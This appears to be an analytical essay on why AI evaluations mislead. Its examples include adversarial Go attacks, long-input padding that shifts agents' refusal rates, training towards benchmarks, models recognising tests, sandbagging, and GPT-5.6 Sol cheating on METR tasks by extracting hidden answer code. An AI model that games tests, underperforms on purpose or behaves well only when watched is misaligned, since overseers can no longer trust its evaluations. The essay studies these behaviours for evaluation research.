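The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the new adversary that beat it at 512 positions per move mostly failed at 4,096. But another adversary, the last in the series, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people could fairly easily see how to counter all of them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

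The Go results show that excellent average performance, even against strong opponents, is weak evidence that a system has no serious flaw, though they don't show that language models have an equally bad one in long-context recall.

### Misleading text and long inputs

Distractors lowered recall scores in Chroma's experiments, but Chroma wrote them in advance. An attacker could try thousands of distractors on one model and keep those that worked, so tests with fixed distractors probably understate how much distractors can lower a model's score.

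Input length alone can also change how safely a model behaves. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts that agents carry out with simulated tools. The researchers padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text and recorded how often the agents refused and how well they completed the tasks.

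GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the time without the extra text and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, or to half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the model neared the limit of its context window, then jumped.

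A refusal rate measured on short inputs therefore didn't even predict the direction of the change. The rate alone also didn't show how dangerous a model had become. Grok refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it was probably failing at the harmful ones too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. A small share of refusals came after the agent had started work, when it might already have done some harm.

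These models are no longer current, and the researchers used the easiest version of a benchmark with only 44 distinct tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reversal between models is large enough to be a warning. A developer who checks that an agent respects a prohibition in a short session should repeat the check at the session lengths people will use.

The study also provides weak evidence about misleading content. GPT-4.1-nano did worst when the added text described other tasks and best when it was unrelated fiction, but Grok showed no such pattern. The researchers sampled these descriptions from a dataset without selecting the ones that made a model fail, so the test was much milder than the one KataGo faced.

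### Training towards the test

A program that generates test items can generate training items just as easily. Developers who don't intend to cheat might still reasonably train a model on look-up tasks to help it remember more, and Xiong and colleagues found that such training could help with real questions. But the look-up score then becomes a worse guide to how the model does on everything else. SeqCoder's high score on synthetic sequences, for example, did not predict how it did on real ones.

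Fresh items from the same generator won't reveal this problem. For example, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained small transformers to continue chess games written as lists of moves. On similar new games, the models trained on the most data predicted legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time, but this accuracy alone doesn't show that they had learned the rules.

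The researchers then had each model play games against opponents that made only legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal one. One opponent moved at random. The strongest opponent chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows the results for a model trained on 16 million games between people.

| Opening moves | Illegal move against random opponent | Illegal move against strongest opponent |
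|---|---|---|
| 10, from the training games | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20, random | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40, random | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60, random | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The random openings work as a held-out generator, a second source of items that follows the same rules but wasn't used in training. They made the model much less reliable, even against an opponent that wasn't trying to exploit it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had not learned the real rules, and they think it looked reliable because it kept steering games into familiar positions.

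Many of the other models in the study became extremely unreliable in games longer than 150 moves, the maximum in their training data. This kind of failure is more familiar from long-context tests.

A held-out generator for a recall test could keep the same underlying task but change the wording, layout and kind of content. StateBench's six formats already allow this kind of comparison. Small models did much better on items in RULER's style than on spreadsheet edits, which could be because they were trained on RULER-like data, or may simply be because they do better with clearer wording.

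A model might also score lower on the hidden version because that version is harder. Testers can check this with a model released before the public version existed. Suppose an old model scores 70 percent on the public version and 68 on the hidden one, while a new model scores 98 and 80. The hidden version seems only slightly harder, so most of the new model's 18-point drop more likely comes from training towards the public one.

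The hidden generator also has to stay out of training, because it becomes another public test once developers train on it or repeatedly use its scores to choose between models. Adding more generators to the training data may not solve the problem, since KataGo trained against a series of adversaries and still lost to a new one.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

During a retrieval task in 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated that part of the input had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the remark as an early sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

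To measure whether models recognise tests, researchers show them transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

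Li's team used 746 transcripts and selected the questions that worked best for each model. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at recognising tests, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

Some of this apparent awareness may be sensitivity to style. In one experiment, all the models that judged transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in ratings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites research by Devbunova on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chats mostly detected the format of the prompt, but a real signal about testing remained after controlling for format.

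Models plausibly recognise artificial-looking tasks more easily than realistic ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a list of cues that models mention in their reasoning, including rigid formats, invented inputs such as mock websites, and benchmarks remembered from training. A public recall test can provide all three cues.

But models can recognise realistic tasks as tests too. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from a set of coding tasks and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. When asked about the likely motive behind them, it nearly always answered that someone wanted a practical job done, but when asked where they came from, it usually said a test. If larger models rely more on context than format, as the title of the other paper indicates, rewriting a task in natural language will do least to disguise it from the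 most capable ones. Some tests may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that people probably don't yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators worry about. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

Models sometimes recognise tests without being asked to look for them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Li and colleagues, who cite both results, treat the rate of such remarks as a lower limit on awareness because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026)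 reports that signs of recognition inside models are substantially more common than remarks about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

There is also evidence that some good behaviour in tests depends on the model knowing it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo researchers altered a model's reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test.

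Even imperfect recognition could let a model pass tests and still misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it, and that its ratings of how likely each session is to be a test follow bell curves of equal width for tests and real sessions. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could misbehave in 28 percent of real sessions but only 1 percent of tests. A set of 100 tests would then have a 37 percent chance of showing no misbehaviour. No one has shown that any model follows such a strategy, but the published levels of recognition would be high enough to make it possible.

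### If a model fails on purpose

A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility especially weakens arguments that a model is safe because it failed a simple test.

Take the earlier example, in which the evaluator started with an estimate of 30 percent, 80 percent of incapable models passed the test, and a failure ruled the capability out. Now suppose that half of all capable models would fail on purpose. A failure then raises the probability of the capability to

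(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 52 percent

The evaluator should be more worried after the failure than before it. This result depends on the assumed share of sandbagging models, and nobody knows the true share.

Running more trials won't help if the model fails deliberately in all of them. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested is also unreliable, because it could lie. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their work nor earlier studies have tested whether models answer this question honestly.

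Sandbagging casts less doubt on high scores than on low ones. A model that can't remember a long input can't choose to pass a good recall test, so a pass on a capability test is harder to fake than a failure, at least if the model can't cheat. The reverse is true for tests of good behaviour, because a badly behaved model can act well for the length of a test.

### One model with three time horizons

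Cheating can make even a pass hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

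METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to improve a score by exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

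| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

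More data would reduce the noise that makes the intervals wide, but the three figures would still disagree because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which two succeed honestly, two fail honestly and six involve cheating. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester drops those attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The tester would still have to choose between these rates after 10,000 attempts.

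Which figure to use depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The lowest figure measures what the model achieves within the rules, given its tendency to break them. It can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest figure measures how often the model gets the required result by any means, including tricks that work only because the task is a test. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

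If the model had made every attempt honestly, each cheating attempt would have become either a success or a failure. Apart from sampling error and undetected cheating, its honest time horizon could therefore be anywhere between the lowest and highest figures. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in judging that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

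The amount of cheating may also depend on the instructions, so a rewritten prompt could change the score without changing what the model can do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because it suggests OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model cheats much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, which a standard pre-release test can't rule out.
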